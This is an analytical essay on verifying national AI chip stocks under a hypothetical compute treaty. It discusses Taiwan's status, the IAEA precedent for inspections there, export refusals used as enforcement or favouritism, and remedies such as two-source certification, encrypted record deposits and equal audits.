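Taiwan's records are the most useful for checking other states' declarations, but its legal position makes them awkward to use. Taiwan lost its place at the United Nations in 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and it is outside most treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The UN's trade database doesn't list Taiwan by name. Most of other countries' trade with it appears under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", a heading that can also include goods whose origin or destination a country has not identified. A certifier using only UN data would have to find trade with the world's main source of AI chips in this residual category. Taiwan publishes its own, much more detailed customs statistics, but it would be difficult to give them official standing in a treaty that Taiwan had not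 been allowed to join.

The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by admitting customs territories that control their own trade policy, whether or not they are states. Taiwan has been a member on that basis since 2002. An AI treaty could use similar wording. China accepted such wording for trade, but might not accept it in a security agreement.

### The IAEA's arrangement as a model

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for more than half a century without treating it as a member state. Taiwan had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it lost its UN seat. When the IAEA recognised Beijing in 1971, inspections continued under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the US. The IAEA describes its relations with Taiwan's authorities as non-governmental and refers to "Taiwan, China" in its reports. The arrangement continued after the US switched its recognition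 to Beijing in 1979.

This is encouraging for a chip treaty because it shows that inspectors can have lasting access to Taiwanese plants without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan is a state. But much of the arrangement's force came from the US. Taiwan worked secretly towards nuclear weapons while inspections were under way, and the programme ended after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist passed information to the CIA. In 1988 the US made Taiwan shut the research reactor involved.

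The IAEA uses its findings in Taiwan to reach conclusions about Taiwan, whereas a certifier under a chip treaty would use TSMC's logs to set the tiers of other states, including China and the US. Beijing might tolerate inspectors in Taiwanese factories and still reject Taiwanese customs data as evidence against its own declaration. If the US were the third party again, it would gain more influence over records that affect its own tier.

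A better version would keep the non-governmental form but replace the US with a state that has no large chip industry. The certifier could also sign contracts with TSMC and the server makers, which would avoid the question of Taiwan's status. But contracts are weaker protection, because a government could order the companies not to comply. The parties would also have to say whose total includes the chips installed in Taiwan. If the treaty copied the IAEA's name for the island without settling this, both China and Taiwan could leave those chips out of their totals.

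### Enforcement or favouritism

A certifier cannot itself punish a state that refuses to declare, but chip-producing states can do so quickly by withholding new chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a state with 250,000 H100e would fall from 1.25% of a 20 million total to 0.5% after one year without new chips. Few governments that wanted an AI industry would accept that loss to avoid declaring their compute. Malaysia's permits and the customer checks that US rules now require suggest that the threat of losing access to chips can produce records that no treaty body has obtained by asking.

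The Diffusion Rule is also the best evidence against relying on this power. It divided the EU according to American judgements about security and foreign policy, and the next administration abandoned it four months later. American policy can also depend on which department prevails. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its November 2026 rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. If a state's tier depended on Washington, it could change even if the state had not bought or sold any chips.

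The threat also applies almost entirely to importers. Neither the US nor China has to fear that the other will cut off all its chips. And if Nvidia and AMD are right that restrictions drive buyers to Huawei, each use of the threat would move some compute out of the records a certifier can check. This risk is modest for now because Huawei's output is limited, but it will grow as Huawei produces more.

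Chip-producing states would support the treaty by refusing chips to a state that files no declaration or turns auditors away. If they refused chips to a state because it was about to reach the upper tier, they would turn the treaty into another export control. A treaty could permit only the first kind of refusal, but governments can usually find a security reason for refusing a sale.

### Testing the remedies

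The parties could require two independent sources before the certifier moved a state to the upper tier. Suppose a state has 230,000 H100e and each source has a standard error of 20,000. A single source would wrongly put the state above the 250,000 threshold about 16% of the time. Requiring two sources would lower that to 2.5% if their errors were unrelated, but it would stay at 16% if the second source merely repeated the first. The rule would also make it easier for states that belong in the upper tier to avoid it. A state with 270,000 H100e would avoid it 29% of the time, compared with 16% under a single source.

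This would limit American influence only if the treaty defined independence by who can control each record. Nvidia's sales records and a US export licence would then count as one source, because the US could control both. The importing country's electricity data could serve as a second source.

A right of reply would let a country like Thailand in the Super Micro example show, before its tier changed, that no site there had enough power for the missing chips. The government would need to see more than a total to answer well, but the supplier's records may be confidential, and a dishonest state could change its account to match them. The certifier could instead let an independent examiner read the full records and put the state's questions to the supplier. The state should also keep its old tier until a fixed deadline, because otherwise a producer could punish it just by accusing it.

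Producers could also deposit their records every quarter, before anyone knew which states would be close to a threshold. To delay disclosure, a company could encrypt the file, leave it with the certifier and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that would change if the file were altered. Quarterly deposits would prevent a government from choosing a convenient moment to release the data, and every party would notice a missing deposit. The certifier would need its own copy of the key, or a producer could still refuse to open the file. The deposits would not reveal whether a file was false from the start.

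Equal audits of chip-producing states are the hardest remedy to obtain, but they have a partial precedent. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, even though the treaty under negotiation would not require it, because other countries complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The agreement took effect in 1980, but it lets the US exclude sites for national security reasons. A similar exclusion in an AI treaty could cover a great deal of compute, since military and intelligence agencies also use commercial data centres.

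Even identical audits would reveal less in states with more compute. A hidden stock of 50,000 H100e would be 20% of the total in a state with 250,000, but only about 0.35% of a US total of 14.4 million. An auditor allowing a 1% error everywhere would find it in the smaller state but miss it in the US. To treat both alike, the treaty would need to set the permitted error as a number of H100e and fund far more checking in the largest states.

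None of these measures would stop a producing state from refusing chips to keep another state below a threshold. The parties could at least require producing states to deposit refused and delayed licence applications along with the approved ones. If the US approved most orders from states with 100,000 H100e and refused most from states with 240,000, the pattern would be visible, and a refused state could cite it in its reply. But companies that expect a refusal may never apply, so the deposited applications would show only part of the effect.
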